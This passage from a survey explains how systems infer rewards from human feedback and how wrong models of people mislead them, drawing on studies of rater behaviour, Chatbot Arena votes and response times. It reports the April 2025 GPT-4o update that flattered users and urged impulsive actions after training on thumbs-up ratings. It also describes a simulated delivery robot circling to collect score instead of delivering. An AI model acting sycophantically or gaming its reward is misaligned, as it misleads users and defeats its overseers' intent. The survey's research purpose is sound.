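Many developers have used the partial-return model successfully, which is puzzling if people judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. If people judge by regret but a system assumes they judge by reward, the scores it learns are the negative of regret. The best action in any position scores zero and every other action scores less, so a system that maximises these scores still behaves correctly if it has learned them exactly.

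In practice it learns the scores with errors, and only up to a constant. Suppose a delivery robot can drive round the block back to where it started, and the scores for that loop add up to 0.1 when they should add up to zero or less. The robot can then collect an unlimited score by circling, and will never deliver anything. If every loop has a negative total, the robot will instead try to end the task, even when it should continue.

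The researchers checked this in 1,080 simulated runs, comparing a system that treated the scores as rewards with one that simply took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the total for the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. Showing raters clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, reduces the problem but does not remove it. The researchers conclude that the mistake is not ruinous on average, but warn that this does not justify relying on the partial-return model.

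For chatbots, the two interpretations currently lead to the same training procedure, because each comparison covers a single reply and developers train the chatbot to score well on that reply alone. The difference would matter if developers added up the scores as rewards over a long conversation.

### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change the raters instead of the preference model. In the same delivery game, they showed some people each clip's total reward or regret, taught others to calculate one of these and judge by it, and only reworded the question for a third group. The first two methods made answers fit the intended model significantly better, while rewording the question worked only in some cases.

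All the participants had learned the same scoring rules, but those trained on total reward answered differently from those trained on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their training changed how people used their reward function to form a preference, not the reward function itself. That is a fair description of this game, because the researchers had fixed the scores and the training didn't change them.

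The distinction may not hold elsewhere. If developers tell raters that "prefer" means "has the higher total", raters can apply that definition, and the training satisfies the assumption without needing to change their values. But people rating a kitchen robot would have to supply the rewards themselves, and the training might influence those too. Someone taught to judge decisions by their quality might come to care less about a broken plate. The experiments could not have detected this because they did not measure any preferences participants already had.

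Training also has to work on tasks where the trainer does not know the right answers. In a follow-up, people learned one of the rules in the delivery game and then compared clips from a new game with a spaceship and different scores. The choices of people trained on total reward still fitted the total-reward model better than untrained people's choices did, but training on regret did not improve the fit to the regret model. The researchers suspect that learning both the regret rule and a new game was too tiring.

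Getting people to follow the assumed model more closely did not always improve learning either. In the original game, people trained on total reward fitted the partial-return model more closely than untrained people, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. Raters can follow the assumed rule well and still give answers that lack information needed to learn a good reward function.

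### Votes between chatbots

Outside the laboratory, researchers do not know the rewards, but they can still check whether any set of rewards would fit people's choices. Xing's theory of limited attention predicts inconsistencies around cycles of comparisons. Xing looked for them in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, each comparing two of 64 chatbots. After Xing excluded ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs remained.

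Xing found that a single score for each chatbot could not reproduce 4.2 per cent of the variation in log-odds. Because chance alone produces some inconsistency, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The same share averaged 2.5 per cent across the simulations, and only 0.8 per cent of them were as inconsistent as the real votes. Apart from a small possibility that the excess is chance, no scalar reward, meaning one number per chatbot, can account for the real votes.

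The result was similar when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair. It was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side, and was no longer significant when pairs with few votes were also included. No individual cycle stood out, so the evidence comes only from the total.

The inconsistency is real but small. By one measure, using the best scores instead of the observed frequencies loses 0.0034 bits per vote, out of a maximum of one bit for a yes-or-no answer, and part of that loss is noise. A league table of chatbots is therefore a good summary of these votes. Raters may still judge poorly, because a consistent preference for long answers would produce no cycles. The excess inconsistency also may not be caused by attention. Different people voted on different prompts, and a chatbot that is better at poetry than at programming could produce cycles even if every voter was perfectly attentive.

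### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update included several changes, among them a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

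OpenAI had reason to think the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so we don't know how much they contributed, though they probably did.

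The tests before release had the same weakness as the training signal. A small number of users tried the new version, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up for a flattering answer has at least two explanations. The person may want flattery, or they may enjoy it in the moment and regret relying on it later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adopted something like the second explanation, saying that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. More ratings would not have shown which explanation was right. OpenAI compared the behaviour with its written principles, which discourage sycophancy, and acknowledged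 that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". In doing so, OpenAI made a sensible normative assumption that did not come from the ratings.

### Clicks and stated preferences on Twitter

Social media companies have relied on this kind of feedback for much longer. Their ranking systems mostly predict what people will click on, share or like. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's system selected for people with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The system showed them more emotional posts and more posts hostile to political opponents.

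Milli and colleagues also asked users what they wanted to see, and found that users did not prefer the political posts the system had selected. Ranking posts by what people said they wanted would have reduced angry, partisan and hostile material, but might also have strengthened echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already hold.

In the audit, two kinds of feedback from the same people conflict, and deciding which to follow requires an assumption about when each is reliable. Survey answers are plausibly a better guide than clicks to what people want when posts are hostile, because such posts can hold someone's attention without giving them anything they value. But survey answers are behaviour too. People may say they dislike angry posts because that is the respectable thing to say, or they may ask for agreeable posts and be better off with some disagreement. The echo-chamber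 result is a reason not to follow the survey answers everywhere.

A newer study of the same platform, now called X, compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held, and found a mismatch. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) traces the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with. If so, even a system that predicted engagement perfectly would produce it.

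### Whether the answers are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers have spent years improving how they combine ratings without first checking that the ratings express preferences. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often barely related. Many people had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from preferences that people construct on the spot, errors caused by the rating task, and genuine preferences, which should stay fairly stable over time and across different wordings.

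One analysis used two public datasets in which people rated AI answers or prompts on a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, it found 683 cases in which someone had rated nearly identical material twice, and in 20 per cent of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, the figure was 36 per cent, although those pairs were less alike. One PRISM rater gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a score of 100 and a differently worded one 0.

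The analysis of these examples relies on the researchers' judgement. Of the 44 PRISM cases in which identical material received scores at least 15 points apart, they classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These cases were selected for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. The researchers judged mainly by content, and called an answer a non-attitude if the material, such as a greeting, gave no plausible basis for a preference. That is reasonable, but it is an assumption about what people can care about. The reactor prompts also count as equivalent only if the rater could tell that they were requests for the same thing, and the second could look to a layperson like a question about efficiency.

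In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores that averaged 13 points lower than those of the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency does more than add random noise. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores could come from the scale itself, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

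Another view is that unstable choices reflect weak preferences. If someone picks A over B three times out of four, the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.1, and a reward model can learn a preference of that strength. On this view, raters with no opinion do little lasting harm, because their answers split evenly and only move the scores closer together. A more elaborate version adds parameters for each rater and each question, so the model can represent some raters as less reliable than others.

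Ghafouri and colleagues agree that choosing an option 75 per cent of the time often reflects a weak preference worth learning from, if the person's choices vary because they weigh legitimate considerations differently each time. They object to treating people the same way when they have no preference or when their answers depend on wording or order.

I think the objection about people with no preference is the weaker of the two. People with no opinion and people who are truly indifferent will both split evenly between A and B, and a chatbot could usually give both groups either answer. Wording and order are more serious because they can push many raters the same way, and collecting more answers then makes us more confident in the wrong result. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress might have a similar effect, but they don't have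 data yet.

Developers could partly test the two views by repeating some questions, both in the same words and in different ones. If a rater has a weak preference for A, A should keep winning by about the same margin however the question is phrased. If the margin changes with the phrasing, developers are partly measuring the effect of the phrasing. They would have to decide which changes of phrasing shouldn't matter, as the café did when it reordered its menu. Passing the test would not prove that the answers mean what developers think. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater will be perfectly consistent whether they always take "helpful" to mean "informative" or always take it to mean "comforting".

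## Simulations: what a wrong model of the person costs

To measure how far a wrong human model misleads a system, researchers need to know what the person really wanted, which they almost never know for real people. They can instead simulate a person with a program that has a chosen reward function and a particular flaw, such as giving too little weight to future rewards. A learning system that assumes a different human model then infers a reward function from the program's behaviour. The researchers can compare the inferred reward function with the true one, or measure how much reward a robot loses by acting on the inferred one.

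Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, considered asking volunteers to report their reward functions and testing whether a system could recover them from the volunteers' behaviour. They rejected the idea because biases might affect both the reports and the behaviour, and an experimenter who was wrong about those biases would never find out.

### A small error with a large effect

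Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct human model leads to a nearly correct reward function. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual action probabilities and those the model predicts. If a model predicts that someone will choose coffee 80 per cent of the time and the true rate is 74 per cent, the divergence is about 0.01.

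They show that a small divergence is not always enough. In their example, someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the reward is highest at a position θ that the system has to infer. The system assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, sees them choose 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that when θ is below 0.001, the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose positions in a tiny interval next to 1. Choosing 1 is then evidence that θ is close to 0, and the system's estimate is wrong by nearly the whole width of the dial. If the interval is a trillionth of the dial's width, the divergence is only about 0.01.

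Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a person for any set of observed actions and any assumed model, as long as actions vary continuously. The divergence can be arbitrarily small, and the observed actions are the person's most likely actions. In their theorem, the squared error exceeds half its maximum. That cannot hold when the system's estimate is in the middle of the range, but a quarter of the maximum is always achievable and supports the same conclusion.

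They consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the flaw has to coincide with the actions the system happened to see. The person with the dial chooses the peculiar stretch less than once in a thousand tries, so a system that watched a hundred choices would usually see only ordinary ones.

### When the error stays in proportion

With representative data, the result is more reassuring. Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by one or more numbers and prove that, under certain conditions,

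average squared error in those numbers ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Here the average divergence covers only the situations the person gets into. The constant c measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as a candidate reward function moves away from the best-fitting one.

The reasoning is simplest with unlimited data. The divergence is how much worse the assumed model fits with the true reward function than a perfect model would. The inferred reward function is the one that fits best under the assumed model, so it fits at least as well as the true one, but no better than a perfect model. The inferred and true reward functions therefore differ in fit by at most the divergence. If moving a distance d from the inferred reward function always worsens the fit by at least (c/2) × d², then the squared distance between the inferred and true reward functions is at most 2/c times the divergence.

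Suppose c is 1 and the model predicts a rate of 80 per cent. If the true rate is 70 per cent, the divergence is 0.028 and the error in the reward is at most 0.24. If the true rate is 75 per cent, the divergence is 0.007 and the error is at most 0.12. Halving the error in the predicted rate halves the limit on the error in the reward. But if c is 0.01, the limits rise tenfold to 2.4 and 1.2, which are useless because a reward that must lie between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1.

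The bound requires that the data single out one reward function and that the fit have a single peak and fall away steeply enough on every side, a property called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it must not become attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues require strong log-concavity of both the person and the assumed model. With unlimited data, the argument above requires it only of the assumed model. This helps because developers can inspect the model but not the person.

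Even simple tasks can break the second condition. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid example where going up is best if one reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. For someone who goes up, that reward could be low or high, so the fit has two peaks. The first condition fails whenever very different reward functions predict the same behaviour, as they do when an observer adds bonuses to states. Hong and colleagues set that problem aside as a separate question.

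In each simulation, the system has to infer only one unknown number. In one set, a simulated person crosses a grid towards a goal, past lava and a nearer stopping point worth less, and the system infers the value of the goal. The person either underestimates the chance of slipping in the wrong direction or undervalues the future. In another set, the system watches a pilot in the game Lunar Lander and infers where the landing pad is. The pilot either misjudges the engines or is only partly trained. In every case, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually as the assumed model of the person diverged from the true one.

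Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten people and trained a network to imitate them. They treated this network as the true person and moved the assumed model towards it in steps, starting from a near-perfect pilot. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model improved. This is encouraging, but each step made the model more realistic in every respect. In practice, researchers might correct one bias and leave another that the first had been cancelling out, as in the café example, where the better predictor was worse at inferring what customers wanted. The researchers also chose where the pad was, so the experiment tested whether a goal could be inferred from clumsy flying, but not whether people's own preferences could be.

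### A slightly wrong discount rate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Among other results, they prove that a system that uses even a slightly wrong discount rate can infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. The discount rate sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. At a rate of 0.98, each step reduces the reward's value by 2 per cent.

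Suppose a person's true discount rate is 0.98 and the system assumes 0.97. Adding state bonuses discounted at 0.98 changes the person's reward function but not their behaviour, so the system infers the same reward function with or without the bonuses. At 0.97, the bonuses don't fully cancel, leaving 0.01 times the bonus of each state the person enters. If the bonuses are in the thousands, this remainder can outweigh everything else in the reward function. The system must then be badly wrong about the person either with the bonuses or without them.

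Hong and colleagues, by contrast, prove that the divergence is at most a constant times the error in the discount rate, but the constant can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and the same two discount rates, the limit on the divergence is 500. This guarantee therefore does not explain why the errors in their simulations were modest.

The two papers differ mainly in which reward functions they allow. Skalse and Abate allow all of them, including ones with huge bonuses that nearly cancel out, which few people seem likely to want. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't excluded. A system would then need to assume something about what people want as well as how they behave.

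Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of numbers. Multiplying every reward by 100 puts the new numbers far from the old ones without changing any preference. A reward function with values near zero is close to its negative, yet the two express opposite preferences. Their own measure compares how reward functions rank courses of action, and under it a wrong value of β alone causes no error.

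### Options the person never had

A system can also be wrong about the choice set, the options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

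The simulated people showed a robot the best route they knew across a grid with lava. The robot knew which route each person chose but had the wrong list of routes the person was choosing from. The table gives the robot's average regret over 24 cases of each kind. Regret is how much less reward the robot earned than it would have with the right list. Reaching the goal was worth 2.

| Robot's mistake about the options | Did the person have the best option on either list? | Average regret |
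|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some | No | 0.23 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.06 |

The mistakes did almost no harm on average when the person had the best option. The first two averages are exact opposites because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns one mistake into the other. The person makes the same choice from either list, so the loss from one mistake equals the gain from the other. A wrong list can help by making the robot more confident of something that happens to be true.

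The last kind of mistake can lead the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose someone knows only two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the other bad route and assumes the person could also have chosen several shorter routes with less lava. The person's choice is the worst on the robot's list, so the robot concludes that they like lava and long journeys. In one case this led to a loss of 24.7 points. A few such cases account for much of the average regret, and the median regret was zero in every row of the table.

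Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, so that it is less likely to leave out any the person had. This should help prevent the worst mistakes, but a long list can also contain options the person never considered, as with the peanuts. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava altogether but never reached the goal. The robot's regret was 0.67.

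### Flaws that reveal more than rationality

Chan and colleagues found in simulations that an irrational person can be easier to learn from than a rational one. They tested eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and random error, in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. They told the system exactly which kind the person had and how strong it was. For seven of the eight kinds, there was at least one strength at which the system learned more from 30 steps of behaviour than it did from a perfectly rational person. Other strengths made inference worse.

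One of their driving simulations shows why. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars under all four possible reward functions, so the merge doesn't help identify which one they have. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if they care little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake if they care a lot. After watching the driver who planned three steps ahead, the system typically gave the true reward function a probability of 50 per cent. After watching the one who planned seven, it typically gave 25 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

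Random errors can be informative too. Someone who always picks the better of two drinks shows which one they prefer, but not by how much. If they sometimes pick the worse drink, and do so less often when the difference is larger, how often they make mistakes shows how strong the preference is.

The system benefits from any of this only if it has the right human model. When Chan and colleagues had it assume Boltzmann rationality instead, the resulting loss was much larger than the differences in loss between correctly modelled flaws. In some cases the system would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. This can happen because the measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. If two reward functions start out equally likely, ignoring the data gives a loss of 0.69, while assigning the true one a probability of 1 per cent gives a loss of 4.6. The assumed β was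 fixed at 10 in the random environments, and a lower value would probably have made the system less confident in its mistakes.

An approximate model of the person often avoided most of the damage. In many of the simulations, a system that knew what kind of flaw the person had, but not how strong it was, did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A system that confused two forms of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting the future too heavily, also did better.

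### Habits and learning

The Boltzmann model also treats mistakes on different occasions as independent, but people often repeat the same mistake. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann model that is given the person's goal still predicts route B on the fifth day.

A system that infers a person's reward from their behaviour can become far too certain if it treats a habit as a series of separate choices. Suppose its model assumes that a person has a 10 per cent chance of taking route A if they only want a short walk, and a 90 per cent chance if they like the scenery. Starting from even odds, one walk along route A makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of scenery, and four walks make them 6,561 to 1. But if the person chose the route on the first day and then stuck to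 it, the later walks add no evidence and the odds should still be 9 to 1. Laidlaw and Dragan propose a model in which people choose a whole policy at once. It predicted the behaviour of real players of a cooking game much better than the Boltzmann model did, but Laidlaw and Dragan already knew the players' goal and did not test whether their model improves reward inference.

People may also change because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that what a system can recover then depends on how it assumes people learn. If it can assume only that a film viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero, it can identify the best kind of film for them by copying their latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the viewer values the other kinds, because someone who settles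 on thrillers may never reveal whether they prefer comedies to westerns. If the viewer keeps choosing with Boltzmann noise as their estimates approach the truth, how often they choose each kind reveals those values as well.

### When real people replace simulated ones

A simulation can measure how sensitive a system is to a human flaw, but not whether people have that flaw. Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed their model exactly. With these teachers, their robot that expects people to teach inferred the dangerous colours better than the plain robot did, as their theory predicts, but it lost that advantage with real teachers.

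The teacher model was not the better fit for 30 per cent of participants, but that explains only part of the loss. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the plain robot was hardly affected. The robot that expected teaching was still more accurate than the plain robot, so the real participants must have departed from the model in some other way, which Milli and Dragan could not identify and therefore could not simulate.

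A robot can sometimes detect that its assumptions are wrong. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate keeping a cup away from their own bodies. The robot considered 19 ways of weighting efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop, each with nine possible values of β, but none took the person's body into account. For movements that had no accidental connection with the laptop, it found all 19 weightings about equally likely and favoured the lowest β. When participants were instead avoiding the laptop, which the weightings did include, the robot inferred the right weighting with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations.

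The same signal can appear when people simply have a different idea of the task. Bobu and colleagues asked participants to keep the cup close to the table. The robot added up the cup's height at every moment, so the best path by that measure dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them, and the robot treated the difference as noise. A single demonstration often left the robot uncertain about what the person wanted, although all 12 together gave the right answer. Bobu and colleagues warn that mistakes are harder to detect when the robot has a richer set of possible rewards, because some reward in the set will nearly always fit the person's behavior.

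### From demonstrations to comparisons

Most of these studies use demonstrations, while chatbots learn mainly from comparisons. The problem Freedman and colleagues describe is smaller with comparisons, because the choice set is the two answers on the screen. It returns if a rater reads only the first answer and clicks on it. The reward model is then trained to score the first answer above the second, which the rater never considered.

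The linear bound applies to comparisons when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the pairs vary enough in every feature, because a Bradley–Terry model then gives a fit with a single peak. But c becomes small when raters are either close to guessing or almost certain, and the bound is then weak. For Xing's three items, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and uneven attention, a developer who assumes equal attention and a β of 0.2 gets predictions within eight percentage points of the real choices, with an average divergence of only about 0.008. But 2/c is about 600, so the bound allows a squared error of nearly 5, which is far more than it takes to reverse the order of A and B, and the fitted model does reverse it. If the reward model is a deep neural network, the fit generally has many peaks, so the bound does not apply in this form.

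Wu's runs with reversed labels are the nearest counterpart for language models, but nobody knew those raters' true rewards. A closer test would have a program with a known reward function choose between chatbot answers. Researchers could give the program a flaw, such as a fixed bias toward long answers, and train a reward model on its choices. They would learn how much damage that flaw does, but would still need evidence from real raters to know how common it is.

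## Ways to narrow the ambiguity: response times, combined feedback and explicit assumptions

A website that records a rater's click can easily record how long the rater took to decide. People tend to decide faster when they clearly prefer one option, so response times may indicate how strong a preference is, which a single click does not. Other proposals add different kinds of data or aim to build systems that act well under weaker assumptions. All of these approaches still assume something about how preferences produce behaviour, but some of these assumptions are easier to check than others.

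### Response times and lopsided noise

Even thousands of choices by one person do not show which option they value more on average, unless we assume something about the noise in how they value the options. Suppose a café customer values coffee 1 unit more than tea on 80 per cent of days, and tea 5 units more than coffee on the other days. She orders coffee four times out of five, but on average she values it less than tea, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. The Bradley–Terry model rules out such cases by assuming that the noise is symmetric.

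In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) prove that response times can replace this assumption, provided people decide faster when they feel a larger difference between the options at that moment. If the customer orders either drink within two seconds, she must have preferred it at that moment by at least a certain amount, which is the same for both drinks. So if she has ordered coffee at least as often as tea within two seconds, within three seconds, and within every other time limit, her average feeling cannot favour tea.

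The customer's orders in the example fail this test. She orders tea quickly and coffee slowly, so her fastest orders are mostly for tea, and the observer should not conclude that she prefers coffee. If she ordered both drinks equally quickly, her orders would pass. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that if the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between options that the person was never asked to compare.

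### The drift-diffusion model

Most uses of response times in machine learning rely on a more specific theory from psychology, the drift-diffusion model. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version with three steps:

1. The person takes in the two options, which uses up some time before any deciding begins.
2. They gather evidence, starting from zero. On average the total moves towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward difference r, but random noise also pushes it up and down.
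3. They choose the first option when the total reaches a threshold a, or the second when it reaches −a. A cautious person has a higher threshold.

The model gives the following formulas, in which tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × a × r))

average deciding time = (a / r) × tanh(a × r)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with 2a in place of β. Choices alone therefore show only the product of a and r, but the second formula can be used to separate them. For example, a customer who says "coffee" 80 per cent of the time might have a β of 1 and a reward gap of 1.386, or a β of 2 and a gap of 0.693. In the model's units, the average decision time is 0.22 in the first case and 0.87 in the second.

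Response times help less with the café's other problems. Someone who reliably names the drink she likes less would take just as long as someone who names the drink she likes more. If a customer's habit of saying "coffee" gives coffee a head start, the habit is detectable because she would say "coffee" faster than "tea". But if the habit adds to the rate at which evidence for coffee builds up, response times can't distinguish it from a stronger preference. The model also measures rewards relative to the noise, so comparing how much two people want the last cup still requires assuming that their noise is equal.

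### What response times add to reward learning

Response times help most when people almost always choose the same option. With a threshold of 1, people choose the better option 99.75 per cent of the time if the reward gap is 3, and 99.9994 per cent of the time if it is 6. A developer would need well over a thousand choices to tell these two gaps apart, but the average decision time halves, from 0.33 to 0.17. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if only choices are used, but much more slowly if response times are added.

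They also tested their method on a public dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. They treated an existing scoring model as the true reward and used the drift-diffusion model to simulate both choices and response times. Their method recovered the scores more accurately than using choices alone. This shows that the method works if raters follow the drift-diffusion model, but provides no evidence that real raters do.

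Response times can also help when people in a group disagree. In Shirali and colleagues' example, anonymous choices could not distinguish a group in which everyone mildly preferred A from one in which a minority strongly preferred B. If everyone has the same threshold, the drift-diffusion model predicts that people who choose A and people who choose B take equally long in the uniform group, but that people who choose B take about a third less time than people who choose A in the divided group.

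Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this difference to estimate the group's average reward difference. They count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and take the average. They prove that this estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, even if each person answers only once.

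Echenique and colleagues ran a test on 13,793 real choices that 98 people had made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They summarised the group's preferences as a direction, which shows how people trade money against delay. The target was an average of Bradley–Terry fits to each person's choices. With 5,000 anonymous choices, their estimate was about 4 degrees from the target, compared with 6 to 7 degrees for a Bradley–Terry fit. Both errors are small, but because the target itself came from Bradley–Terry fits, the test shows agreement with that model and not with independent evidence of what people wanted.

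The estimate also depends on everyone having the same threshold. A hasty person with a mild preference looks like a careful person with a strong one, so the hasty person's preference would get too much weight in the average. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) extends the approach to systems that adapt to a new kind of person from examples in their input. It proves that choices alone are not enough for this in general, but that choices and response times together are enough if people follow the drift-diffusion model. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) presents a method that also covers other models of how people decide.

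### When faster does not mean stronger

Xing examined 31,854 judgements in which 25 people decided which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so it was known which bar was closer and by how much. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while a single response time carried 0.035 bits. Even the larger amount is very small, so response times become useful only over many answers.

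People's sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold, with the slope relating that difference to the log-odds of a correct answer ranging from 0.45 to 2.70. A developer who gave everyone the same β would therefore badly misjudge some of them. One extra second spent looking at a bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, though people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

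This task asked people to judge angles rather than state preferences, and everyone could see how the angles differed. The drift-diffusion model also gives a reason to doubt Xing's suggestion that response times could distinguish hidden differences from small ones. If raters do not notice that one answer gives a dangerous dose, no evidence builds up for either answer, and they should take as long as they would over a true tie.

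Response times are harder to interpret when people rate text, because raters need time to read. A long answer takes longer to judge even if the preference is strong, and some people read faster than others. People may also deliberate because the choice matters to them, or click quickly because they want to finish.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to avoid some of these problems by assuming only that faster answers reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar answers, such as those from one rater. They rank the answers in each group by speed and train the reward model to put a larger reward gap between the two options when the answer was faster. In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, their method matched the performance of a Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83 per cent as much data. A method that used the same formula to link time to reward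 for every rater did worse than one that ignored the times.

Kaufmann and colleagues found that response time was not a useful sign of preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared AI answers. They suggest that the extra questions raters had to answer, such as explaining their choices, may have obscured the relationship. Agreement between the four raters of each pair worked better, and raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. But agreement can also be a misleading measure of preference strength, since four raters who all favour longer answers will agree for that reason.

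A more basic limit is that response times show, at best, how strongly something drove the choice. If raters can see at a glance that one answer is longer or more flattering, they may choose it quickly, and the method will infer a strong preference even if they would not endorse it after more thought.

### Combining kinds of feedback

If a person's words and choices are wrong in different ways, comparing them can expose the errors. Suppose a viewer's survey answers imply that documentaries are worth 8 to her, while her viewing implies that they are worth 3. Each figure is her true value plus an error, so subtracting one from the other removes the true value:

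8 − 3 = (error in survey) − (error in viewing) = 5

A system can therefore infer that at least one figure is wrong, whatever she wants, but not which one. She may exaggerate in surveys to seem cultured, or be too tired in the evening to watch what she values. A system that gives equal weight to both sources will estimate about 5.5, which neither source supports.

A third kind of feedback may help. If her ratings the next morning imply a value of 7, they support the survey, unless the same wish to seem cultured affects both. Comparing kinds of feedback cannot reveal an error that affects them all equally. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a supplement helps them sleep will ask for it, buy it and rate it highly. Their feedback is consistent, and a system could conclude that they want the supplement for its own sake.

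In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Rohin Shah suggests assuming that speech and action mostly agree. This also requires rules for what to do when they don't. In 2018 he knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts, though he pointed to one set of proposed rules that nobody had tested on real problems. Such conflicts do occur in practice, for example between Twitter users' survey answers and their clicks.

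*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes combined feedback as a process of elimination. Each comparison or demonstration rules out some reward functions, and the true one should be among those that remain. If none remain, at least one assumption about the feedback must be false. But if the mistaken assumptions are compatible with each other, some reward functions will remain, and the true one may not be among them.

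### Learning the flaws as well as the reward

A system could try to learn a human model from behaviour instead of choosing one in advance or training raters to fit one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used a neural network as the human model and trained it together with the reward function. They tested this on simulated people with known biases.

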